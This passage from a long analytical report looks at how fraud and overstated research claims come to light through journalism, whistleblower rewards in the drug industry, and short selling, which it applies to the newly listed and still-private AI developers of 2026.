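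In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts later that year. Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155, and the judge ordered them to repay $452 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2025, and the Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (2026), *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*.

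The inspection and the voided results are better evidence than Holmes's conviction that the Edison failed. The conviction does not prove this by itself, because prosecutors also relied on false claims about revenue, the military and business partners. The evidence about the technology also came much sooner. CMS reported its findings three months after the article, while the SEC settlement took 29 months and Holmes's conviction more than six years. The problems had stayed hidden for about two years before the article, counting from the public launch in late 2013, or about five, counting from 2010, when prosecutors said the conspiracy against investors began.

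### How far other cases can follow Theranos

Before Carreyrou's investigation, the press had helped build Theranos's reputation. The *Journal*'s own opinion pages ran an interview with Holmes around the time of the 2013 launch, more than two years before the paper published his investigation. Carreyrou says the interviewer took all her claims at face value. In June 2014 a *Fortune* cover story reported that Theranos offered 200 tests without a syringe, which its writer later called a "whopping false statement" in Fortune (2015). The SEC listed media articles among the ways Theranos had misled investors.

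Outsiders could also check Theranos's results once it sold tests to the public. Any patient could repeat a test at another laboratory, and any doctor could compare the two reports. During the company's first ten years there were no such patients, and the doubts were confined to employees and a few business partners. A reporter investigating a technology that nobody outside the company can use, such as an unreleased AI model, would have to rely far more on insiders.

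Regulation made those insiders more useful. The split-sample results existed because laboratories must take proficiency tests, and Shultz could report a specific violation of the rules to an agency with the power to inspect the laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration normally reviews testing machines before their makers can sell them to laboratories, but Theranos could start selling tests without that approval because it used the Edison only in its own laboratory.

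The case also depended on some luck. The tip reached Carreyrou through three people without first-hand evidence, just after he had finished another long project. His newspaper could pay for months of reporting and stand up to Boies, and its owner chose not to protect his own investment in Theranos.

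## Whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry

Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the test data behind their products, and government health programmes pay for many of those products. An employee who knows the data are false therefore has an agency to report to and, in some cases, a large reward to claim.

### How the two reward systems work

Qui tam suits come under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly making false claims for payment from the government. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, set out the procedure for a federal appeals court:

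- The whistleblower files the complaint under seal and serves it only on the government.
- The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the suit, and the court can extend this period.
- If the government joins, it takes the lead. If it declines, the whistleblower can go on alone.
- The government can still step in later if it has good cause, and can ask the court to end the suit over the whistleblower's objection.

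A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined and 25% to 30% if it did not. Suppose a company used false test data to sell the government $10 million worth of a drug, and the court counts the whole sum as a loss:

- Damages: 3 × $10 million = $30 million
- Whistleblower's share if the government joined: $4.5 million to $7.5 million
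- Whistleblower's share if it declined: $7.5 million to $9 million

The SEC pays whistleblowers who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Awards total 10% to 30% of the sanctions. The whistleblower does not file a lawsuit. Cassava Sciences, a drug company whose case appears below, paid the SEC $40 million, so awards on that sum would total $4 million to $12 million.

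The SEC accepts independent analysis of public information as well as inside knowledge, so an outside scientist can qualify. Qui tam suits are harder for outsiders because the law restricts suits based on allegations that are already public, unless the whistleblower is an "original source". Arnall Golden Gregory's *Heightened Standards and Procedural Bars* explains that this can mean someone with independent knowledge that materially adds to what the public knows. Whistleblowers must also describe the fraud in detail. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an outsider's suit against a pharmacy and Heritage Operations Group. Skadden's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path to Dismissal of Outsiders' Qui Tam Actions* (2026) describes the ruling as a sign of how hard these cases are to bring without inside information.

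Many research overstatements qualify for neither a qui tam suit nor an SEC whistleblower award. Presto's false claims about its drive-through software misled investors, but a qui tam suit was not possible because nobody had billed the government for the product. SEC awards require a minimum penalty. Theranos raised more than $700 million, but the penalty in the SEC's settlement with Holmes was $500,000, half that minimum. A start-up that has spent its investors' money may have little left to pay a penalty, however serious its deception was.

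The qui tam system also faces a constitutional challenge because it lets private people enforce the government's claims. In 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the system does not violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Rules Qui Tam Provisions Don't Violate Constitution*. The court left open whether the president has enough control over these suits. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have seen "serious questions" here.

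### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest maker of generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that have lost patent protection. To sell a copy, a manufacturer must show regulators that the drug delivers the active ingredient as the original does and stays stable in storage. Dinesh Thakur had access to the test data as the company's director of research information and project management.

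- **August 2004:** Thakur's manager asked him to check the data that Ranbaxy had submitted to regulators around the world. Thakur's review found that the company had invented or altered results for many of its drugs.
- **2005:** Thakur left the company in April. In August he wrote to the FDA under an assumed name.
- **2007:** He filed a qui tam suit in a federal court in Maryland.
- **2008:** The FDA banned about 30 Ranbaxy drugs from the US market because of manufacturing problems at plants in India, according to Business Standard.
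- **2009:** The FDA accused Ranbaxy of falsifying data and test results in drug applications, and stopped reviewing drugs made at one of the plants.
- **May 13, 2013:** Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

Thakur said in a statement that he went to the authorities only after the company failed to correct the problems. "It left me with no choice," he said, according to the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013).

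Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, four of them for knowingly making false statements to the FDA. The criminal case therefore established that Ranbaxy had lied to its regulator and had sold adulterated drugs from two Indian plants. The civil part of the settlement resolved allegations about false claims to government health programmes between April 2003 and September 2010, but no court tested those allegations.

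Thakur's reward was much smaller than 15% of the $500 million, because criminal fines and the states' money did not count towards it. Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013) gives the breakdown:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine and forfeiture | $150 million |
| Civil payment to the states | $118.2 million |
| Civil payment to the federal government | $231.8 million |
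| Thakur's award, from the federal civil payment | $48.6 million |

The award was 21% of the federal civil payment, or just under 10% of the total.

The reward probably did not prompt Thakur's first disclosure, since he wrote to the FDA well over a year before suing. It may have mattered more afterward, because the authorities needed an insider's cooperation for years. His lawyer told the Associated Press that Thakur's information had led to the government's earlier actions against the company.

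Secrecy was the main disadvantage. The court unsealed Thakur's suit only on the day of the plea, about six years after he filed it. Patients and doctors learned of the FDA's accusation in 2009, more than three years after his first message to the agency and nearly six years after the earliest claims in the civil case. A sealed suit gives investigators time to collect evidence before the company can destroy it, but patients keep taking the drugs in the meantime.

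### AveXis and Novartis

Whistleblowing like Thakur's depends on an employee deciding to come forward. In 2019 a company itself told the FDA about false data, but only after the agency had approved the product.

AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis, developed Zolgensma, a gene therapy for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. At $2.1 million a dose, it was the most expensive drug in the world, according to Dyer (2019), in *Novartis delayed notifying about gene therapy data manipulation until after approval*. Staff at AveXis had manipulated data from a test of the product's potency in mice. An FDA memo, quoted by Awesome Capital (2019), gives the key dates:

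- March 14: AveXis appears to have known of the manipulation by this date.
- May 24: The FDA approved Zolgensma, 71 days later.
- June 28: AveXis told the FDA, 35 days after the approval.

The public learned of the data problem on August 6, 2019, when the FDA published *FDA Statement on Data Accuracy Issues with Recently Approved Gene Therapy* (Marks, 2019). The problem affected only a small part of the product testing data and none of the human trials. The FDA kept Zolgensma on the market but objected to the delay in reporting the problem. Novartis (2019) responded that AveXis had disclosed it voluntarily and that the evidence for the treatment remained compelling.

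Both accounts can be true. AveXis did report itself, but it let the FDA finish its review using data that people in the company already knew were unreliable. No outsider could have noticed, because the mouse results were in a confidential application. The public record doesn't show that anyone at AveXis went to the agency during those 71 days.

An employee who had gone to the FDA might still have earned nothing. A qui tam suit succeeds only if the false information mattered to the government's decision to pay, and the FDA said it would keep the drug available even after learning the truth.

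### Cassava Sciences: the accusation

The scientists who accused Cassava Sciences, a Texas company developing an Alzheimer's drug called simufilam, were outsiders who stood to profit from the accusation.

In September 2020 Cassava announced the final results of a mid-stage trial. It said that 28 days of treatment had "significantly improved every measured biomarker" of the disease compared with a placebo, according to Cooley PubCo (2024). The biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, were the levels of certain proteins in patients' spinal fluid. Cassava also reported improvements in cognition of up to 46% over placebo, and then raised $260 million from investors. Hoau-Yan Wang, a medical professor at the City University of New York (CUNY) and a consultant to Cassava, had measured the biomarkers and co-written much of the earlier laboratory research behind the drug.

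In August 2021 Jordan Thomas, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, filed a citizen petition with the FDA. Anyone can use such a petition to formally ask the agency to act. The petition alleged that some of the research looked manipulated and asked the FDA to halt Cassava's trials. Thomas's clients were David Bredt, a neuroscientist who had led research at large drug companies, and Geoffrey Pitt, a cardiologist and professor at Weill Cornell Medicine. Both had sold Cassava's shares short, and the petition disclosed this.

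Much of the petition's evidence came from published images of Western blots. This test separates the proteins in a sample and shows each as a dark band, which is darker when there is more of the protein. Two real bands are never exactly alike. If the same band appears twice under different labels, or if a band has a sharp edge against its background, someone may have copied or pasted it. Thomas also paid Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, to examine research linked to the drug, and Schrag found many images that appeared altered or duplicated.

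Anyone can check this evidence by opening the paper and comparing the bands, which isn't possible with unnamed interviews like those in Scorpion's report on IonQ. But an image doesn't show who altered it or why, and journals often compress images in ways that create misleading marks. Even a copied band doesn't show what the real experiment found. Only the original films and notebooks can answer these questions. A CUNY committee that investigated Wang reported in 2023 that it could not resolve the allegations on their merits because Wang had not produced the original data.

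The FDA denied the petition in February 2022. It said that a citizen petition was not the right way to request an investigation and that its answer did not reflect any decision about the allegations, so the denial was not a finding that Cassava's data were sound.

### Cassava Sciences: what the authorities and the trials found

On September 26, 2024, the SEC (2024) announced that Cassava and two former executives, Remi Barbier and Lindsay Burns, would pay more than $40 million over misleading statements about the 2020 trial. According to the SEC, the full set of patient data showed no measurable improvement in episodic memory, the ability to recall events. The agency also charged Wang with manipulating the trial's results, and Wang paid $50,000. Cassava Sciences (2024) said that the charges against it were based on negligence and that it had neither admitted nor denied them.

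The drug then failed. After disappointing results from its late-stage trials, Cassava ended the Alzheimer's programme in 2025. These trials were much larger than the 2020 one and are the best evidence about whether simufilam helps patients. They are weak evidence about fraud, because most Alzheimer's drugs fail even when the early research is honest. Suppose that 90% of drugs with honest early data fail, and 99% of those with false data. Someone who thought fraud and honesty equally likely before the trials should put the chance of fraud at only 52% afterwards:

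- (0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52

In June 2024 a grand jury indicted Wang on charges of putting false data into applications for federal research grants. In October 2025, after the parties had selected a jury, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case "in the interests of justice". The judge dismissed it on October 23, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again.

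Dykema (2025), the firm that defended Wang, called the outcome a "complete vindication" and described the petitioners as profit-seeking short sellers. The firm attributes the collapse of the case to the exclusion of unreliable expert testimony, the prosecution's failure to disclose evidence that helped the defence, and a successful objection to the way prosecutors had picked jurors. The first reason bears directly on the science, while the other two are failures by the prosecution that reveal little about whether the data were genuine. No jury heard the evidence, and Wang remains innocent in law.

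Reuters reported in February 2026 that Cassava said the Justice Department had also ended its investigation of the company. In June, Cassava agreed to pay investors about $31 million over its claims about the study, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cassava Reaches $31 Million Accord Over Alzheimer's Drug Study* (2026). The settlement was more than a third of the $86 million in cash the company had in early May.

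| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Cassava mislead investors about the 2020 trial? | The SEC alleged that it did. Cassava paid $40 million without admitting it, and no court held a trial. |
| Did Wang manipulate the trial's results? | The SEC charged Wang with doing so, and Wang paid $50,000. No jury decided the question. |
| Did Wang commit a crime? | Not established. The court dismissed all charges permanently. |
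| Did someone alter the older laboratory images? | Outside scientists found signs of it. Without the original data, nobody has settled the matter. |
| Does simufilam help Alzheimer's patients? | The late-stage trials gave no sign that it does. |

Cassava now calls itself Filana Therapeutics and is working on epilepsy (Fierce Pharma, *Filana leaves Cassava roots behind amid branch into epilepsy*). In September 2026 the FDA lifted a hold on testing simufilam in patients whose epilepsy comes from a rare genetic disease (The Biotech Times, *Filana Therapeutics clears FDA hold on simufilam for TSC epilepsy*, 2026). Permission to run a trial is not a judgment on the earlier data or on whether the drug will work.

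In this case, short sellers raised allegations that the qui tam system could hardly have brought out. Simufilam was never on sale, so apart from research grants, the government had paid nothing that a suit could recover. Bredt and Pitt had no jobs at Cassava to lose, and the petition appeared 11 months after the company announced its results. The SEC brought its case 37 months later. The short positions also made it easy for Cassava to talk about the accusers' financial interest instead of the bands.

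### Brook Jackson and the vaccine trial

Ventavia Research Group, which ran three of the sites in Pfizer's late-stage trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director in September 2020. Jackson soon became worried about departures from the trial's protocol and breaches of regulations, and recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling participants until it fixed them. After repeatedly raising her concerns with her supervisors, she contacted the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, about two weeks after she started, saying she was not a "good fit".

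Jackson filed a qui tam suit under seal in January 2021 against Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, a company that managed the trials. The public heard about her allegations in November that year, when a medical journal, the BMJ, published an investigation based partly on documents she had supplied. The courts then dealt with her suit as follows:

- **January 2022:** The government declined to join, and Jackson went on alone.
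- **March 2023:** The trial judge dismissed her claims in Truncale, in *Order and Opinion Granting Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, but later let her file a revised complaint.
- **2024:** The government stepped in to end the case, and the judge agreed in an *Order Granting the United States' Motion to Intervene and to Dismiss*.
- **November 13, 2026:** The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in full.

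The government argued that the claims lacked merit and conflicted with its public-health policy, and that the suit would heavily burden several agencies. The Fifth Circuit held that the trial judge had acted lawfully in letting the government intervene and end the case. It did not hold a trial on what had happened at Ventavia's sites.

Some of Jackson's allegations are much stronger than others. She could describe what she had seen at the sites where she worked, but her revised complaint also alleged that Pfizer's submissions to the FDA contained fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious side effects. Someone who had spent two weeks at a contractor would not normally know how Pfizer had compiled its results. Ventavia's sites also enrolled only about 1,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 participants, so poor work there could not by itself have produced the overall result.

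The government, the supposed victim, kept buying the vaccine after Jackson told the FDA what she had seen, which is good evidence that her concerns would not have changed its decision to pay. But the government had also authorised the vaccine and urged people to take it, so it had its own reasons to avoid a public trial. A qui tam suit is a poor check on a product that the government is committed to, because the government controls the suit.

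Jackson also sued Ventavia for retaliation and lost. To win, an employee must have taken lawful steps to stop fraud against the government, and the employer must have known about those steps and dismissed the employee because of them. *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* (Reiss, 2026) explains that the court did not find that Jackson had taken such steps or that Ventavia knew of any. Scientists and other technical staff who complain that a study breaks the rules may have no protection under the False Claims Act unless the complaint is about cheating the government out of money.

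### Whether rewards attract good tips or weak ones

Companies have long argued that large rewards encourage baseless accusations. Jackson's suit may look like an example, but neither it nor a single success like Thakur's can show whether the companies are right.

The best evidence on the quality of tips comes from Dyck and colleagues' comparison of industries. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where qui tam rewards are common, yet weak suits were if anything rarer there than in other industries. The comparison is indirect because it uses shareholder suits, and imprecise because only 30 of them were in health care.

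Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. That was a third more than the year before. The number of suits alone doesn't show whether they were any good, so it helps to look at the money they recovered. Blank Rome's *DOJ Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025* puts recoveries from qui tam cases at about $5.3 billion, divided as follows:

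- Cases the government joined: $3.0 billion
- Cases it declined: $2.3 billion

This is weaker evidence than it seems that whistleblowers often win without the government. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the year's total includes a $1.6 billion verdict, now under appeal, against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen. The government had declined to join that case. Without it, the declined cases brought in about $0.7 billion, less than a quarter of what the cases the government joined did. The government's decision to join is therefore a fairly good sign of a strong case, although its support also makes any case easier to win.

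The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and paid 48 people a total of more than $60 million, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. That is about one award for every 560 tips, but it is not a success rate, because awards are usually for tips from years earlier. An accurate tip also earns nothing if the SEC already knew the facts, chose not to act, or collected $1 million or less.

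The SEC's tip system and qui tam suits probably attract different mixes of allegations. Sending the SEC a tip costs almost nothing, so people with vague suspicions have little reason to hold back. A qui tam suit requires a detailed complaint and usually a lawyer, who often works for a share of the award and has good reason to reject weak cases. Whistleblowers who sue also risk having to pay the other side's legal fees. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld an order for $479,656 in legal fees over a frivolous suit about a programme that audits Medicare payments, according to Law360's *5th Circuit Affirms Attorney Fee Award Of Over $479,000* (2026).

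Rewards have probably increased the number of valid reports in health care, and there is no good evidence that they lowered the quality of reports. The published totals for the SEC's programme don't show how many of the additional tips are accurate.

### What the drug industry's rules provide

Thakur's report worked because of four features of the US drug industry. Ranbaxy had to give the FDA its test results, so an employee could compare the company's records with a file the government already held. Prosecutors could treat false entries in that file as crimes without showing that any investor had relied on them. The FDA could also send inspectors to the plants. And because government programmes bought the drugs, the government could recover public money and Thakur could receive a share.

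The whistleblower channel failed or worked badly when one of these features was missing or weak. AveXis had filed its data with the FDA, but the agency could not detect that they were false until the company told it. Cassava had no sales to the government, so its accusers sought their reward in the stock market. In Jackson's case, the government was the buyer but did not want its money back.

Before approving a drug, the FDA also normally expects controlled trials in patients, with a plan and a measure of success fixed in advance. Most technology companies never face such a test. Cassava's trials showed whether its drug worked while the dispute over images and motives was still going on. Presto could choose its own measure of accuracy, and an employee who knew the figure was misleading had no regulator's file to compare it with.

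## Which AI developers can be sold short

US law does not require AI developers to prove that their technology works before they sell it, whereas the FDA normally requires this of drug companies. People who doubt an AI developer's claims therefore depend more on short sellers, journalists and whistleblowers, but short sellers can bet against only some developers.

### The position in December 2026

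| Developer | Shares | What a short seller would be betting against |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Listed for many years through its parent company, Alphabet | Advertising and cloud computing as well as AI |
| Meta | Listed for many years | Mostly advertising |
| SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models | Listed in June 2026 | Rockets and satellites as well as AI |
| Anthropic | Listed on November 19, 2026 | Almost entirely AI |
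| OpenAI | Private | No shares that outsiders can readily borrow |

Anthropic is the first big publicly traded company whose business is AI alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. This matters to short sellers because if one of Google's models worked less well than the company said, the news would affect only a small part of Alphabet's value, and whoever discovered it would earn little by shorting the stock.

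OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing by June 2026, as had SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. OpenAI's filing is confidential, so investors cannot read it, though the SEC can. In October 2026 Parekh wrote that the company was expected to list in 2027.

Many smaller developers were also private at the start of 2026, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong that January.

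### Why legal scholars want private shares to trade

Companies now stay private, and so out of short sellers' reach, for much longer than they used to. Pollman reports that start-ups take an average of twelve years to list, and that companies raised more than $3 trillion in 2017 through offerings they did not have to register with the SEC. Anti-fraud law covers those sales, but Pollman finds that the authorities enforce it lightly and argues that they should do more.

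Winship explains that fraud is harder for the authorities to notice at private companies because they lack the regular disclosures, market price and shareholder class actions that help expose it at public ones. One of Winship's examples is Lucent Polymers, an Indiana company that said it could turn scrap into plastic meeting tough standards for strength and flame resistance. Its technical director wrote in an internal email of "a level of dishonesty going on (which I am part of)". While Lucent was private, an outsider who found that email could not have profited by shorting its shares. The company changed hands twice, and two former executives reportedly made millions of dollars, before the SEC sued them in 2019.

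Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, turns this point into a proposal in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns*. ("Unicorns" are private start-ups worth more than $1 billion.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who learns of misconduct at a listed company can profit by trading before other investors find out.
2. This profit gives short sellers, analysts and financial journalists a reason to investigate, so misconduct comes to light more often and sooner.
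3. Managers who expect exposure misbehave less.
4. Private companies' shares rarely trade, so nobody can earn that profit from them.
5. Venture-capital funds, which do know these companies well, have little reason to speak up.
6. Private companies can now raise as much money as listed ones, and can therefore do as much harm with less scrutiny.

Wansley concludes that the law should push large private companies to let their shares trade.

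Karpoff and Lou's study and the SEC's randomised pilot are good evidence of a link between short selling and the detection of misreporting, but both concern financial accounts. Nobody has shown that short selling makes companies describe their technology more honestly.

Wansley's account of venture capital is persuasive. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups and expects one great success to pay for the rest. The fund loses the same $10 million whether a start-up collapses in scandal or never finds a customer. Checking before investing could save the money, but publishing doubts afterwards would not. A fund that declines to invest has no reason to warn anyone either, because it cannot trade on its opinion and wants other founders to like it. The start-up then raises money from whichever investor is easiest to convince. Theranos fits this description, since many venture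 capitalists walked away when Holmes would not give them specifics, and others invested.

The largest AI developers also have big technology companies as investors. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in a $26 billion private sale of shares that accompanied Anthropic's listing, according to Constantin. A company investing billions in one developer has good reason to examine the technology first, and the expertise to do it. But it has even less reason than a venture fund to publish bad news, because that would lower the value of its stake and it might lose a customer for its chips or computing services.

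The Nikola case is weaker support than Wansley suggests. Wansley writes that the company might never have been exposed if it had stayed private, but neither Paul Lackey nor Bloomberg's reporters needed it to be listed to learn the truth about its truck. The safer claim is that a private Nikola would probably have lasted longer. Wansley does accept that nobody yet knows whether unicorns in general are more prone to scandal than listed companies.

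The proposed reforms would let wealthy and professional investors resell private shares without a holding period. They would also abolish a rule that effectively forces a company to go public once it has 2,000 such shareholders. If a company let any shareholder resell its shares, including an executive, it would have to let all shareholders do so. A company whose shares traded widely would have to publish limited information about its operations and finances.

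These changes would make private shares easier to sell but not necessarily easier to short, because a short seller needs an owner willing to lend them. Many shareholders in a fast-growing start-up are employees and early backers, who seldom lend to people betting against the company. A summary of operations and finances would also omit test logs, which usually contain the evidence about a technology.

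### Platt's objections

Platt (2021), in *Unicorniphobia*, replied that scholars had exaggerated the danger of unicorns, and made three objections:

- Pushing these companies towards public status might not make them behave better, and could make them worse.
- Critics lean heavily on Uber and Theranos but barely try to show that their reforms would have prevented the harm those two companies did.
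- The present rules bring benefits that the reforms would put at risk. Platt's example is Moderna, which grew for years as a private company before it developed a COVID-19 vaccine at great speed.

Nikola gives some support to the idea that a stock market listing can encourage exaggeration. Trevor Milton made his boldest claims just before and just after the company listed, because he then had members of the public to sell to. The listing also attracted the short seller who exposed him.

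The objection about Theranos is fair but hard to settle. Some of the company's early doubters might have shorted it if they could have borrowed its shares. But most of the decisive evidence was inside the laboratory, and the employees who had it were more worried about legal action than about share prices.

Moderna is a less convincing example, because Platt chose it knowing that it had succeeded. The study by Liu and colleagues suggests that a short seller's campaign against a young Moderna could have done real damage. But the rules that let Moderna work in private also let Theranos do so, and investors could not reliably tell the two kinds of company apart in advance. The case shows that scrutiny can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the benefit.

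### Early trading in Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering (IPO). They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $81.91 on November 24, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). No single piece of news explained the fall, so it is weak evidence of what investors think of the technology.

A short seller can borrow only shares that somebody is free to lend. The IPO covered 1.127 billion of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares, or about 8.4%, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling for a set time after a listing, cover most of the rest. The company is releasing those shares in stages:

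| Date | Shares that holders may start selling |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19 | 353 million |
| February 2 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The number of shares that can trade will have more than doubled by early February, to about 2.75 billion. The shares should become easier to borrow as this happens, so a short seller who doubts the technology has a reason to wait.

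At the November 24 price, 8.4% of Anthropic is worth about $92 billion. The $10 million position in the earlier expected-profit example would need only about 122,000 shares. Small funds can therefore probably short Anthropic, though the fee could still make it a bad bet.

Investing.com reported rising bets against Anthropic in *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. Reliable figures for the short interest or the borrow fee are not yet available. US brokers report short positions only twice a month, and the totals come out more than a week later, so the official statistics contain little data on the company, which listed on November 19.

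The headline also suggests why the bets are rising. Many traders short a newly listed company before a lock-up ends because they expect insiders to sell, and they would do so even if they believed all its research claims. Also, no one can yet calculate abnormal short interest, as Karpoff and Lou did, for a company with two weeks of trading history and hardly any peers.

Traders can also buy put options, which require no borrowing. By noon on November 24 they had exchanged almost 500,000 option contracts on Anthropic, about 300,000 of them puts, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). The largest single trade was a $7.5 million purchase of puts that gave the buyer the right to sell at $75 until mid-December. The buyer paid $6.85 a share, so the trade makes money only if the price falls far enough:

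- $75 − $6.85 = $68.15

The shares were at $77, so they had to drop by more than 11% in about three weeks. Unlike a short seller, the buyer could lose no more than the $7.5 million. But an option that expires so soon is of little use to someone who thinks a research claim is false and doesn't know when the truth will come out.

Option prices also implied that traders expected very large swings, at a yearly rate of 96%. With about 252 trading days in a year, that works out at roughly 6% a day:

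- 96% ÷ √252 ≈ 6%

Brendel and Ryans found that share prices fell by an average of 4% around an activist short seller's report. For Anthropic, a fall of that size would be an ordinary day's movement, so neither investors nor a court could easily attribute it to a report.

SpaceX has traded for longer than Anthropic. Its shares took 21 trading days to fall below their offering price, Inquisitr notes, compared with about four for Anthropic. Its first lock-up expiry more than doubled the number of publicly traded shares, and another 12.9 billion will become tradable by mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. But a short seller who doubted a claim about Grok would also have to bet against SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

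Two prominent criticisms of Anthropic appeared around its listing. The research firm New Constructs said in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, while its opening price implied more than $2 trillion. On the day of the share sale, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Neither is an activist short seller's report, and neither accuses Anthropic of claiming a technical result it did not have. It is too early to draw conclusions from the absence of such a report or accusation. Hindenburg published its report on Nikola 14 weeks after the merger that took the company public, and the same interval would put a report on Anthropic in late February 2027.

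### Substitutes for shorting a private developer

Someone who doubts OpenAI's claims can short a listed company that owns part of it, such as Microsoft or the Japanese group SoftBank. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can do this, and shares in a company the size of Microsoft are cheap and easy to borrow. The difficulty is how little the price would move. Suppose a listed investor is worth $3 trillion, its stake in a private developer is worth $150 billion, and the exposure of a false claim cuts the developer's value by 40%:

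- Stake as a share of the investor's value: $150 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 5%
- Fall in the investor's share price: 5% × 40% = 2%
- Gain on a $10 million short position: $200,000

That is less than half the $500,000 that research and legal work cost in the earlier example, so the bet would lose money even if the short seller were certain to be right. A smaller investor with most of its money in one developer would be a better target.

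Investors' financial accounts can show how they value a private developer. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a markup of billions of dollars that Amazon recorded on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, before the listing. But such figures reflect what other investors recently paid, so if those investors believed a false research claim, the figures would reflect that too.

Short sellers can also target suppliers, especially the companies that rent out data centres full of AI chips. Median short interest in these companies was 16.8% of tradable shares, the highest of the technology groups that the investor Tunguz compared. Short interest in one of them, CoreWeave, rose sharply again in early June 2026, according to Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026).

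Shares in AI companies can be very expensive to short. Borrow fees for CoreWeave rose well above 100% a year in 2025, according to Interactive Brokers, and traders had borrowed nearly every share available. The share price fell 41% that summer, from a peak of $187 to $110. A short seller paying a 100% annual fee would profit from a fall that large only if it came within about five months.

Bets against AI developers' suppliers are mostly about debt, the lifespan of chips and future demand for computing. A developer that overstates its progress still pays for its computers, and may order more of them if the false claim attracts new investors. Exposing the claim would hurt its suppliers only if the developer then lost customers or funding, so a supplier's share price is a poor measure of whether people believe the research.

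On private-share platforms, wealthy and professional investors can buy stock from employees and early backers. Nasdaq Private Market handled $12 billion of trades in 2018, before AI developers reached their huge valuations. But a sceptic who owns no shares can only decline to buy. Companies usually have the right to buy the shares first, and many let directors and managers sell while preventing a wider market from forming, which Wansley calls selective liquidity. An employee who knows that a claim is false could sell quietly at a good price, but this would risk breaking insider-trading law and wouldn't warn anyone.

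Some crypto exchanges have offered derivatives on a private developer's valuation. These are contracts that rise and fall with an estimate of what the company is worth, without involving any of its shares. Before Anthropic listed, buyers of one such contract paid 1% an hour to keep their bets open, according to Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic*:

- 1% × 24 hours × 365 days = 8,760% a year

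In contracts of this type, the fee normally goes to traders betting on a fall. A sceptic could have earned money by holding the contract, whereas an ordinary short seller pays to keep a position open. Few people did this, which suggests that the market was limited. The exchange capped the total size of the bets, and a brief jump in the price could wipe out a trader who had bet with borrowed money. The contract's price followed enthusiasm for the company, and no one could earn enough from trading it to pay for a serious investigation.

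Investors have also been able to trade a fund of companies linked to Anthropic since August 2026. Options Analysis Suite's *ANTW Short Volume* shows that short sales made up 67% of the fund's trading on August 28, but they came to only 21,000 shares. The figure counts every short sale that day, including those that dealers reverse within minutes, so it does not measure short interest.

Prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date, come closest to a bet on research itself. Access depends on the platform and the country, and the sums bet on a narrow technical question are usually far smaller than in the stock market. The main problem is that the platform typically settles bets using public announcements or published scores, so a developer that misled the public would also cause the market to pay the wrong side. A sceptic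 would have to find a question that is settled by an independent test.

### What else a listing adds
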